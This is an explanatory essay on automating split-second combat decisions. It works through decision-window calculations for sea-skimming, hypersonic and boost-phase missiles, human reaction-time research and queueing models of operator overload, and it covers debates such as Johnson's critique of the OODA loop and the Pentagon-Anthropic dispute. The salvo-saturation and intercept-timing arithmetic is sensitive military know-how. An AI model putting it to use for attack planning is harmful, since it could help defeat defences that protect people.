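# Can machines react fast enough in combat? Human reaction limits, information overload and the automation of split-second responses

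## What is the argument for automating split-second combat decisions?

Automated response in combat means a machine detects an attack and fires on it without waiting for a person to approve the shot. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, most of them guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre counted more than thirty nations that use them to protect ships and bases against salvos too fast for people to handle, with a person watching who can step in. Scharre is a former soldier who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The dispute is over how much further to extend automation. Supporters say that modern attacks leave people too little time, or bury them in too much information, for their judgement to help. Critics answer that those seconds are the last chance to notice that the target is a friend or an airliner.

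A hypothetical example shows what takes up time in a combat decision. A warship is sailing off a busy coast when four new objects appear on its radar within half a minute. Two are low and fast, one is high and slower, and one keeps fading in and out.

First, the radar has to detect each object among waves, birds and weather. The ship's computer then links successive radar returns into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. To identify an aircraft, the ship sends out an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, and a coded reply marks the aircraft as friendly. A missing reply is only weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft with a broken set wouldn't reply either. Next, an officer decides whether to fire, with what, and at which track first. The last stage is the engagement, when the ship fires on the chosen target,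 and its missile or shells still need time to get there.

All of this has to happen within the decision window, the time between detecting a possible threat and the last moment when a response can still work. The crew could make a false alarm, by shooting at the high, slow track when it is an airliner, or a miss, by holding fire on a real missile. The crew's firing threshold is the amount of evidence it requires before shooting, and lowering that threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

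The crew can also share the work with the machine in different ways. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a person stops it. With the human absent, nobody approves the shot or is in a position to stop it. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, gives the Phalanx as its example of a human on the loop. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence. In its automatic mode, it engages whatever meets conditions fixed beforehand. The categories are less distinct in practice, because a sailor who is formally on the loop cannot stop a gun that finishes firing before she can reach the switch.

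### The argument and its three versions

Stripped down, the case for automation runs like this:

1. In some attacks, information arrives and events unfold faster than people can process them.
2. People in that position respond by reflex: a familiar cue sets off a trained response, and nobody weighs alternatives.
3. Machines can go from cue to response faster than people can.
4. So machines should make these responses.

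Even if all three factual claims are true, the conclusion follows only if the person contributed nothing but a reflex. People rarely state this assumption, but it deserves more attention than the claims about speed.

People who make this argument switch between three different claims when they say "faster than people can process", and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The impossibility version of the argument is that no person, however well trained and rested, could respond in time. Whether this is true depends on distances, speeds and human reaction time (the time between a signal appearing and a person starting to respond), so arithmetic can largely settle it case by case. Where it is true, requiring a human in the loop amounts to giving up the defence.

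The overload version of the argument is weaker and probably covers more cases. A person could respond in time to one missile, but not to six missiles, a friendly helicopter and three alarms at once. *Human vs Machine*, a Cipher Brief article on the war in Ukraine, says that the number of cheap drones, together with AI that picks out targets, has cut the time from spotting a target to striking it from days to minutes, and that the limit is now what a person can perceive and authorise.

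Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that when decisions pile up, people bundle many small decisions into one approval, defer to whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The person is still officially in the loop, but the machine is in effect deciding. Hill and Gerras cite a user of Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who spent about 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human". If they are right, the choice is often between openly letting the machine decide and letting it decide while a person nominally approves.

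That is a serious point, though the Lavender example does not quite fit the ship. The officer who approved those targets was not under fire, and his own organisation could have slowed the pace it had set, which a crew under missile attack cannot do. Overload can also be reduced without removing the person, by adding people, improving displays, or having a machine sort the tracks and leave the decision to fire to the crew. Overload justifies automating that decision only if these remedies fall short.

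The rivalry version of the argument has little to do with human limits. It is that even if a person could respond adequately, an opponent who automates the response will be faster and will win. Supporting it requires evidence about opponents and about whether speed within an engagement decides wars. Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, doubt that it does. They argue that a small Ukrainian force denied Russia's Black Sea Fleet access to open water by using data from each engagement to keep modifying its drone boats, not by making faster decisions within any single fight.

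### How the argument developed

The overload and impossibility versions of the argument date back to at least 2001. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Adams (2001) predicted that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and that the volume of data would make it hard for people to intervene at all. He was forecasting more than recommending. *Parameters* republished the article in 2011.

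By 2015 the idea was moving towards policy. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, told a Washington audience that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except that a machine should do the protecting "when you're under attack, especially at machine speeds". His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire on those heading for empty ground. This is perhaps too easy a case, because rockets carry no people. Work's line between protecting people and using lethal force is much harder to hold when the fast-moving object might be an aircraft with a crew.

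Work also gave the best-known version of the argument from rivalry. As Scharre reports it, he asked how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". The last phrase implies that a worse decision might beat a better one by coming sooner. In the 2015 speech, Work hypothesised that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, would drift towards full automation. He bet that well-trained people working with machines would beat them, and he did not conclude that the United States should copy their machines.

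Two years later, the retired Marine general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain named the trend in their article "On Hyperwar", which C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) introduced to a wider defence readership. According to MeriTalk (2018), the word "hyperwar" goes back at least to the Second World War and meant war in several theatres at once. In an extract from their book published in the magazine FORCE, Allen and Husain instead use it for conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so that the response becomes nearly instantaneous.

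The most careful recent statement of the argument is an opinion essay that The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, published in 2026. The essay argues that AI can shrink most of the decision cycle to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person handles the "decide" step, a limit rivals may not accept. It says this is "not a blanket case for autonomy" and confines itself to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome. It also challenges defenders of human review to explain what a reviewer contributes without redoing the machine's work, since redoing it would leave little time saved.

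The essay starts with computer security, citing the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take, on average, to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. That interval fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects one minute by 2028. These figures measure how quickly an attacker can prepare a weapon, so they do not apply to the ship. The time a ship's defender has once a missile is on its way depends on the missile's speed and how far away the radar detects it. The essay treats lethal force as the harder case because its consequences cannot be undone.

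The Pentagon also used missile defence as its example in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over limits on the models' military use. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. People on the government's side said Amodei had answered that officials could call the company. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said all its proposed contract terms allowed missile defence.

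By Anthropic's account, the two sides disagreed about fully autonomous weapons more broadly, not about the case the Pentagon chose. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that current AI is "not reliable enough" for such weapons. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes Michael as saying on a podcast that a Chinese hypersonic missile might leave "90 seconds to respond", and that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. Ninety seconds is ample time to press a button, so his worry was whether a person could pick out the target. He added that an automated counterattack in space would carry little risk. Both points may be right for missile defence in space, but neither does much to support automation in a crowded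 strait.

### Boyd's loop and Johnson's objection

The cycle in the definition of hyperwar comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned strategist, who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). In the popular version, the side that completes the loop faster wins, because its opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. If speed alone decides who wins, removing the slowest component, usually a person, is an obvious improvement.

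In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) argues that this misreads Boyd. Boyd's fuller version gives orientation more weight than the other three steps. Orientation is the interpretation of observations in the light of experience, culture and unfolding events, and it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". Without it, observations mean little. Johnson objects that machines speed up the other steps without supplying orientation, and that a faster loop leads to the wrong action sooner if the interpretation is wrong.

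Scharre tells the story that best illustrates this. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported, at its highest confidence level, that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had the same data as the computer, but he found it strange that a surprise attack would consist of only five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, and he was right, because sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had triggered the alarm. Unlike the computer, Petrov had a view of how a nuclear war would plausibly begin, and he had minutes to apply it, which the crew of the ship may not have.

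The 2026 Cipher Brief essay says that AI can compress both observing and orienting to near zero, which leaves the human decision as the bottleneck. Johnson disagrees and argues that orientation is the part that does not compress. They seem to mean different things by "orientation". A computer can label a track "hostile" in a fraction of a second, but that doesn't mean it can recognize as quickly that the label is implausible today because of something outside the radar data.

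Johnson's argument has limits. He writes mainly about command decisions, such as whether to escalate or when to sue for peace, and he grants that automation is generally an asset when information is good and the judgement predictable. A missile skimming the waves towards a ship in open ocean may be such a case. His account of what AI cannot do also dates from 2022 and could weaken as systems improve. But Johnson also reports critics who find the popular version of Boyd's loop of little use beyond air combat and short of empirical support, which weakens the rivalry argument for automation where it relies on the loop.

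### What would have to be true

The impossibility version of the argument holds only if the decision window in a given case, counted from detection rather than from when someone noticed, is shorter than the fastest competent human response. The overload version requires evidence that removing the person works better than reducing their workload; showing that crews perform badly under load is not enough. The rivalry version holds only if the opponent's machine is fast and also accurate enough for its speed to be useful. Every version also requires that the machine's false alarms and misses be no worse in actual combat than those of the people it replaces.

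The remaining step in the argument, which usually gets no comment, is that if the sailor would only have reacted by reflex, nothing is lost when a machine responds instead.

One reason to doubt the argument is that a trained person's reflexes depend partly on what she knows. If the morning briefing mentioned friendly helicopters returning low from the north, she will respond somewhat differently to a low track from that direction, without anyone having to program the change. People also hesitate, which can be fatal but occasionally gives someone time to see a mistake. And different crews make different mistakes, while a fleet running one version of the software can make the same mistake on every ship.

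But automation may also bring a benefit, because it can replace a reflex with a deliberate decision made earlier. Engineers and officers can calmly set the conditions for automatic fire months ahead and test them against cases that no frightened sailor would have time to think through. The machine will not be tired or scared when it has to act. People still do the work of orientation, but they do it in advance, for the situations they foresee. This works as long as the ship meets one of those situations. In any other situation, the machine will still fire if the conditions match, and the outcome then depends on whether anyone on board has both the time and the information to recognize that it should not.

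## How much time does an attack leave for a decision?

Some attacks leave the crew no time to decide, but others leave a minute or more. In *Should Properly Programmed AI Take Control Of Fast Moving Battlefield Action?*, Osborn (2021) wrote bluntly about drone swarms and salvos of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound: "There just simply is not time." How long the crew has can depend as much on the position of the radar as on the speed of the missile.

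### The formula

For a ship or base that shoots down an incoming threat, the decision window is:

decision window = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ threat speed − interceptor flight time − system delays

The detection range is the distance at which the sensors pick up the threat. The intercept range is the shortest distance at which the defender is willing to hit it, since wreckage from a missile destroyed too close can still hit the ship. Dividing the difference between the two ranges by the threat's speed gives the time the threat takes to travel from one to the other.

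The interceptor has to reach the meeting point by then, so its flight time reduces the time left for a decision. So does the time the radar needs to take several looks and establish a track, the computer needs to calculate where to aim, and the launcher needs to fire.

News reports tend to give the time to impact, which is the detection range divided by the threat's speed. This overstates the time to decide because it leaves out these deductions. In early 2024, the destroyer USS Mason was defending ships in the Red Sea against the Houthis, a Yemeni militia. Her captain, Justin Smith, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he could see ballistic missiles one to two minutes out, and had 9 to 15 seconds of that to decide what to do. The interview is reproduced in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Smith did not say what took up the rest of the time,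 but it was probably the interceptor's flight and the system's delays.

### A missile skimming the sea

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the water, because the curve of the Earth then hides them from the ship's radar for most of the trip. The distance at which they come into view is the radar horizon. The engineering site RF Essentials gives the standard formula, which allows for the atmosphere bending the beam slightly downwards. With heights in metres, it simplifies to:

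radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

Suppose the radar is 20 m above the water and the missile flies at 5 m. The horizon is then 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. Suppose also that the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon, that the ship must hit it at least 5 km away, and that the interceptor averages 600 m/s. The missile must travel 22.6 km to reach the 5 km mark, and the interceptor takes 8.3 seconds to get there.

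A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 22.6 km in about 75 seconds. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time leaves about 67 seconds, not yet counting system delays. At 1,000 m/s, roughly three times the speed of sound, the missile covers the distance in 22.6 seconds, and the same subtraction leaves about 14. The times to impact are 92 and 28 seconds, so the deductions use up about a quarter of the time to impact for the slow missile and half for the fast one.

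System delays reduce the available time further. Boord and Hoffman's textbook examples in *Missile Defense Problem* allow 10 seconds between detection and launch, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses 8 for a hypothetical air-defence system. Subtracting these delays leaves 57 to 59 seconds against the slow missile and 4 to 6 against the fast one. The delays may already include some time for a person to approve the shot, in which case the crew has slightly more time.

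Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped develop the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, made a similar calculation. In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) assumed an effective horizon of about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and a missile travelling half a nautical mile per second, which would hit the ship 20 seconds after appearing. They wrote that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, so an arrangement with a human in the loop "cannot be used in this case".

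Their conclusion is stronger than the 20 seconds suggests, because with the same 5 km intercept and 600 m/s interceptor as above, their missile leaves only about 6 seconds, before subtracting system delays. But 15 seconds is how long a crew's procedure typically took, and a crew that had decided beforehand what to fire at might need less. The calculation therefore rules out that procedure, but not quite every role for a person.

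If the crew wants to see whether the first interceptor hit before firing a second, the first has to meet the missile much farther out, which leaves less time to decide. In the worked example, this cuts the window for the slow missile from 67 seconds to about 55, even if the crew judges the result instantly. For the fast missile there is no window, because the first interceptor would have to launch about 8 seconds before the radar could detect the missile. Automating the steps after detection cannot fix that. The ship has to fire several interceptors without waiting, use faster ones, or detect the missile sooner.

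Speed also matters less than it seems when the missile flies high. A missile at 20 km altitude is above the ship's horizon from about 600 km away, so the radar's power limits how soon the ship can detect it. Suppose the radar detects the missile 200 km away, flying at 1,700 m/s (about Mach 5), and the ship wants to hit it 20 km away with an interceptor averaging 1,000 m/s. That leaves about 86 seconds to decide, before subtracting system delays, which is longer than for the subsonic missile near the water. Osborn's hypersonic salvo may still defeat the ship because such missiles are hard to hit, even if there is time to decide.

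### What a salvo does to the window

In the worst case, four missiles arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, which cuts the 67 seconds to about 17 per missile and the 14 seconds to less than 4. One decision can sometimes cover a whole group, for example when four identical tracks come in from the same direction, and a ship with several operators can divide the tracks among them. The task is harder if one of the four tracks might be a friendly aircraft, because that track needs its own decision.

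The launcher also uses up time. The chance of stopping an entire salvo, using the equations in Prengaman and colleagues' article, is:

chance of destroying every missile = (1 − (1 − p)^M)^N

In this formula, p is the chance that one shot succeeds, M is the number of shots at each missile and N is the number of missiles. The formula assumes that shots succeed or fail independently. If each shot works 80% of the time, one shot at each of four missiles stops all of them only 41% of the time. Three shots at each raise that to 97%. Prengaman and colleagues concluded that a ship typically needs about three shots per missile.

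That means twelve launches. With a single launcher that needs 5 seconds between shots, the interval in one of Boord and Hoffman's examples, firing all twelve takes 55 seconds. Even against the slow missiles, the launcher has to fire the first shot within about 12 seconds of detection. Against the fast ones, it can fire only three times in the 14 seconds available, which is not enough for one shot at each missile. A machine that decided instantly would face the same limit, so a second launcher would help more.

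Real attacks can also combine weapons that travel at very different speeds. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported that two destroyers escorting merchant ships through the Gulf of Aden defeated three ballistic missiles, three attack drones and a cruise missile over 30 November and 1 December 2024. When such weapons are in the air together, the one that appears first may arrive last, so a computer that ranks them by how soon each must be stopped saves the crew time.

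### Buying time with earlier detection

The detection range is the term in the formula that defenders can change most. Boord and Hoffman point out that mounting a radar four times higher doubles its horizon, but the height of a ship's mast is limited. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m has a horizon of about 235 km for the missile flying at 5 m. Sea clutter and the radar's power would usually reduce that range, so suppose an aircraft above the ship detects the missile at 100 km. The window for the fast missile then grows from 14 seconds to about 87, and for the slow one from 67 seconds to about five minutes.

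An outpost also adds time. A second ship with the same radar, stationed 30 km closer to the attacker, gives 30 more seconds against the fast missile and 100 more against the slow one, minus the time the network takes to pass on the track. In both cases a person can still make the decision and has longer to do so.

Crews can also get warning before a missile is launched. In a *60 Minutes* transcript published by Rev, Rear Admiral Mark Miguez said his strike group in the Red Sea would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and come under attack 5 or 10 minutes later. The group worked out that the Houthis were using the drones to aim. Crews can't tell from such a drone which later track will be hostile, but they have a few minutes to get ready and check which friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby.

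Aircraft cannot stay up forever, an enemy can jam the network, and no sensor can detect a missile before its launch. If an attacker fires the slow missile from a coast 15 km away, then however good its aircraft are, the ship in the example has about 25 seconds, minus system delays.

### Rockets and drones at close range

An attack from very short range leaves almost no time for a decision. A rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 m, travelling at 250 m/s, arrives in 0.4 seconds, and the vehicle's defences have to detect it, aim and hit it within that time. A person would need much of that time just to start moving, and would have none left to identify the object. The short distance matters as much as the weapon, since a guided missile fired from 2 km at the same speed would take 8 seconds. People can still decide in advance whether and where to switch on a system that responds automatically.

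A small attack drone is slower, but soldiers often notice it late. At 30 m/s, a drone first noticed 60 to 100 m away arrives in 2 to 3 seconds. If the soldier has to hit it at least 20 m away to avoid the blast, he has 1.3 to 2.7 seconds, including the time to raise and aim his weapon. A trained soldier might hit the drone in that time, but he could hardly check whose it was. A sensor that detected the drone at 1 km would give him more than 30 seconds, so the lack of time comes mostly from late detection.

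### Ballistic missiles during their boost phase

An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first three to five minutes of its flight. Missile defenders want to hit it during this boost phase because it has not yet released decoys. The deadline for hitting it is the moment when it has gained enough speed for its warhead to reach the target. The time left to decide is the time between the first estimate of the missile's path and that deadline, minus the interceptor's flight time.

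The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates how much time a defender would have to intercept two North Korean missiles. Detecting the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 takes about 30 seconds from launch, and calculating where to send an interceptor takes another 15. To protect Boston, the interceptor has to hit the missile by about 145 seconds after launch, which leaves about 100 seconds for any decision and the interceptor's flight. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for longer. The calculation is ready 65 seconds after launch and the interceptor has to hit by about 260 seconds, which leaves about 195 seconds for the decision and flight.

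The study uses "decision time" for any extra wait after the first estimate of the missile's path, during which the defender can check whether the launch is real, what kind of missile it is and where it is heading. Every second of it shortens the distance an interceptor can cover, so a defence in orbit needs more interceptors to have one close enough. The study estimated how many it would take to defend most of the continental United States, leaving out some northern cities:

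| Attack | Interceptors in orbit with no decision time | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

A person could decide within those 30 seconds, but allowing that time requires 25% to 38% more interceptors against the liquid-fuel missile and more than twice as many against the solid-fuel one. For interceptors based at sea or on aircraft, this trade-off sometimes doesn't arise. Against a Hwasong-18 launched at Boston from northern North Korea, the study found no safe position from which even its faster interceptor could arrive in time with zero decision time, so removing the person from the decision would not make that defence work.

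The defender also needs the 30 seconds to collect data on the missile, however quickly the decision itself is made. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, notes that a solid-fuel missile travels less than 10 km between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, so the defender learns very little about where it is going. By 75 seconds it has gone about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, so the defender can tell what kind of missile it is. A computer deciding at 45 seconds would have the same poor data as a person, and might waste one of the few interceptors within reach on a harmless rocket. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society study, said in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), a talk on American plans for such a system, that the short decision time would increase the risk of firing by mistake.

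There are other ways to gain time. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, modelled delays of 75, 50 and 30 seconds before an interceptor could launch, and argued that airborne radar could shorten the delay. Cutting it from 75 seconds to 30 would save 45 seconds, more than the whole decision time in the table.

In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) propose launching as soon as the system has identified a threat and correcting the interceptor's course as better data arrive. Wright is sceptical of firing very early, because the corrections need extra fuel, which makes the interceptor heavier. Priedhorsky and Wells's design relies on engines with adjustable thrust, and they leave the difficult problem of reliable early detection for later work. If the design worked, a person might be able to call off the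 interceptor during part of its flight, though the defender would still have used up that interceptor.

### Which tasks leave no time for a person?

The examples fall into three groups by the time they leave.

| Time available | Examples | Could a person respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a second | Rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 m | No |
| Seconds to a minute | Small drone noticed late; sea-skimming missile detected by the ship's own radar; ballistic missile fired at a ship; boost-phase defence with 30 seconds to decide | Depends on warning, numbers and how much checking the decision needs |
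| Minutes or more | Slow cruise missile detected early by an aircraft; intercontinental missile after its boost phase; most ground targets | Yes |

The claim that no person could respond is fully true only of the first group. In the second group, a soldier with 2 seconds or a crew with 5 can do little more than carry out a response they have already prepared, while a minute is enough to call an aircraft on the radio. According to the *60 Minutes* transcript on Rev, four American warships in the Red Sea shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles, and their captains had 9 to 15 seconds to decide. Trained crews can therefore act in that time, but those interceptions don't show whether they could also recognise an airliner.

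The time left for a decision can also change during a single attack. An intercontinental missile may leave 30 seconds for a decision during its boost phase, but it then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, according to the American Physical Society. A defender who intercepts it while it coasts has far more time to decide but has to tell the warhead from decoys.

Choosing targets on the ground usually belongs in the last group. A building does not move, and a truck driving at 15 m/s takes more than a minute to cover a kilometre. The attacker has until the target leaves or hides, and can often follow it or wait for another chance. Even the compressed cycle that The Cipher Brief described in Ukraine, from spotting a target to striking it, took minutes. Some ground targets shoot back, which can leave much less time. A tank crew that meets an enemy tank at close range may have only seconds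 before the enemy fires, which is much closer to the time the ship has.

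## How fast can people decide, and what does information overload do to them?

A person can react to a simple signal in about a fifth of a second, which is fast enough for all but the closest attacks. Working out what the signal means takes much longer, and people have to judge several signals more or less one at a time.

### The parts of a reaction

Psychologists divide a reaction into perception, choice and movement. Perception is quick, with a sound reaching the brain in about 0.01 seconds and a sight in 0.02 to 0.04. Choice means working out what the signal is and picking a response. Movement is pressing the key or trigger.

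In a simple reaction test, with one signal and one response, young adults take about 0.19 seconds on average to press a button when a light comes on, and about 0.16 seconds for a sound. *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011) describes earlier tests in which police officers in Tempe, Arizona fired a gun when they saw a light. The officers took 0.31 seconds, including 0.08 seconds to move the finger. When they had to read several rows of lights to decide whether to shoot, the total rose to 0.56 seconds. Movement time hardly changes with the difficulty of the task, so the officers spent nearly all of the extra 0.25 seconds deciding.

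In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick measured how this extra time grows. He sat people in front of ten lamps, each with its own key, and lit one at random every five seconds. His result, which the American psychologist Ray Hyman extended a year later, is now called the Hick-Hyman law:

RT = a + b log2(n + 1)

RT is the reaction time and n is the number of equally likely signals, each with its own response. The constant a is the time taken by everything except choosing, and b is the time added by each bit of choice. One bit is the information that halves the number of possibilities. The 1 stands for the possibility that no signal has come.

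With illustrative values of a = 0.2 seconds and b = 0.15, the reaction time for one possible signal is 0.2 + 0.15 × 1, or 0.35 seconds. For seven signals it is 0.2 + 0.15 × 3, or 0.65 seconds, and for fifteen it is 0.80 seconds. Doubling the options therefore adds little time, as long as the person already knows which response goes with which signal.

Hyman added that people respond faster to signals they expect. A crew that has waited all week for a missile will respond quickly to one, and probably more slowly to anything else. Practice also reduces the time that extra options add, to little or nothing for very familiar signals such as words a person has read thousands of times. A well-drilled response is fast partly because the person has hardly any choosing left to do.

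### Why combat is slower than the laboratory

Blair and colleagues measured reactions to a person raising a gun. They had 24 officers, most of them from SWAT teams, confront 30 students playing armed suspects from ten feet away. The suspect held a gun pointed at the floor or at their own head. The officer, already aiming at the suspect, ordered them to drop it. Four in five suspects had been told to shoot instead, whenever they chose. Both sides fired wax bullets, and the researchers checked the video frame by frame to see who fired first.

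In the 159 exchanges analysed, the suspects fired an average of 0.38 seconds after their gun hand first moved, and the officers fired 0.39 seconds after that same movement. The officers fired at the same time as the suspect or later in 61% of exchanges. When they were faster, it was by less than 0.2 seconds, so most suspects would still have got a shot off. The suspect had already decided to shoot, while the officer had to perceive the movement, interpret it and choose a response before moving.

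Blair and colleagues call this a best case. The officers were experienced and knew the suspect was armed. They faced only one suspect in good light, nobody moved around, and nobody's life was at risk. Moderate excitement speeds up reactions, but extreme stress slows them. Averages also hide occasional lapses of attention, which can make a reaction far slower than the rest, and a defender has to plan for these slow reactions too.

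A ship's crew has more to do than the officers did, because it also has to identify the track, perhaps by radioing the aircraft, and get an order to fire. Prengaman and colleagues put a typical manual decision at 15 seconds, more than twenty times the 0.65 seconds the formula gives for a choice among seven signals. Laboratory times are therefore a minimum, and a crew gets close to them only when it has decided beforehand what to fire at.

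If a machine replaced only the sailor's eyes and finger, it would save perhaps half a second of the 15 seconds. To save the rest, it would have to do the crew's checks faster or skip them.

### Ten bits per second

Under the Hick-Hyman law, a person who takes 0.15 seconds per bit processes about 6.7 bits a second. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Hick's result implies that this rate stays the same however many options there are. The psychologist Paul Fitts found a similarly steady rate for hand movements when he expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits and divided it by the time people took.

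*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) made similar estimates for a wide range of human behaviour and arrived at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A champion who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft also manage about 10. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards almost everything that reaches it.

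The estimate of about 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from roughly 5 bits per second for choice reactions to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, accepted the estimate for conscious tasks but told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

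Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly distinguishes choosing a movement from carrying it out. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses which face to turn only a few times a second, but each turn involves many fine adjustments of grip and force that the estimate leaves out. A gunner's hands can likewise follow a target smoothly while the gunner decides much more slowly whether to shoot. Jiang also points out that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they don't rule out that people think faster than they can act.

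The estimate of 10 bits per second can't be used to calculate how many targets a crew can classify per minute. Classifying a track as friendly or hostile takes only one bit, which at that rate should take a tenth of a second. Crews take far longer because they spend most of the time gathering evidence.

Zheng and Meister's point that people do one thing at a time is more useful here. When two tasks compete for a person's attention, the second has to wait until the brain has dealt with the first, a delay psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Even chess grandmasters think through possible moves one after another. A radar operator can see twenty tracks at once but must decide about each in turn.

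### Overload as a queue

A queue is a reasonable model of information overload. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to identify each new object, or contact. She can clear two a minute. If contacts arrived at perfectly regular intervals and more slowly than that, none would have to wait.

Real contacts arrive in clusters, and some take longer to handle than others. In the simplest model, contacts arrive at random and handling times vary randomly around an average of 30 seconds. At 1.5 contacts a minute, the average contact waits 1.5 minutes before the operator gets to it, even though she is idle a quarter of the time. At 1.9 a minute, the average wait is 9.5 minutes. She can't save idle time for the next cluster, so the queue grows steeply as the arrival rate approaches her limit of two contacts a minute.

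The slow sea-skimming missile in the worked example left about 67 seconds for a decision, before subtracting system delays. In the model, an operator who receives 1.5 contacts a minute finishes 57% of them later than that, even though her workload on paper would suggest she had spare capacity.

These are long-run averages, and a raid may be over in minutes, but even a short burst can create a serious backlog. If four contacts a minute arrive for three minutes, she clears six of the twelve in that time, and the last to arrive waits about three minutes.

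If four contacts a minute keep coming, the operator has to spend less than 15 seconds on each or drop some. To halve her time per contact, she has to leave something out, such as the radio call or a second look at whether the track is climbing. She then has only the quickest cue to go on, for example that the object is low, fast and coming closer. In this way, overload can make even a calm, well-trained operator decide by reflex instead of judgement.

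In the same model, adding a second operator who takes contacts from the same queue cuts the average wait at 1.9 contacts a minute from 9.5 minutes to about 9 seconds. If a machine instead removes half of the contacts because they are plainly harmless, the wait falls to about 27 seconds. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the operators never need to consult each other and that the machine never removes a real missile. At four contacts a minute, two operators would fall behind again. Still, a crew that is only slightly overloaded may need another operator or a better filter much more than a weapon that fires by itself.

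### What people do when they fall behind

The American psychologist James G. Miller studied information overload in experiments that he published in 1960. He had people respond to signals that came faster and faster. At first they kept up. Then their output levelled off at a ceiling, and under a still heavier load it fell. Miller listed seven ways in which they coped, which are easy to picture on the ship:

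| Coping strategy | What a radar operator might do |
|---|---|
| Omission | Ignore some contacts altogether |
| Error | Label a contact wrongly and leave it uncorrected |
| Queuing | Put contacts off until there is a lull |
| Filtering | Look only at certain kinds of contact, such as low and fast ones |
| Approximation | Settle for "probably hostile" instead of identifying the aircraft |
| Multiple channels | Split the contacts with a colleague |
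| Escape | Stop doing the task |

Queuing works in an office, but not against a missile that will arrive before the operator gets to it. Filtering and approximation are faster, but they are also the responses most likely to make a crew misidentify an airliner. Miller's volunteers responded to abstract signals with nothing at stake, so his experiments are better evidence of which shortcuts people take than of how often a trained crew would take them.

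Machines can also cause the overload. Hill and Gerras, writing after the first press reports on Lavender in April 2024, expect AI to add to it in high-intensity war. More sensors, more autonomous weapons and closer links between them produce more decisions, while the people making them have less control over the pace. Each delay also makes the next decision more out of date. An intelligence officer who used Lavender described the result: "the targets never end. You have another 36,000 waiting."

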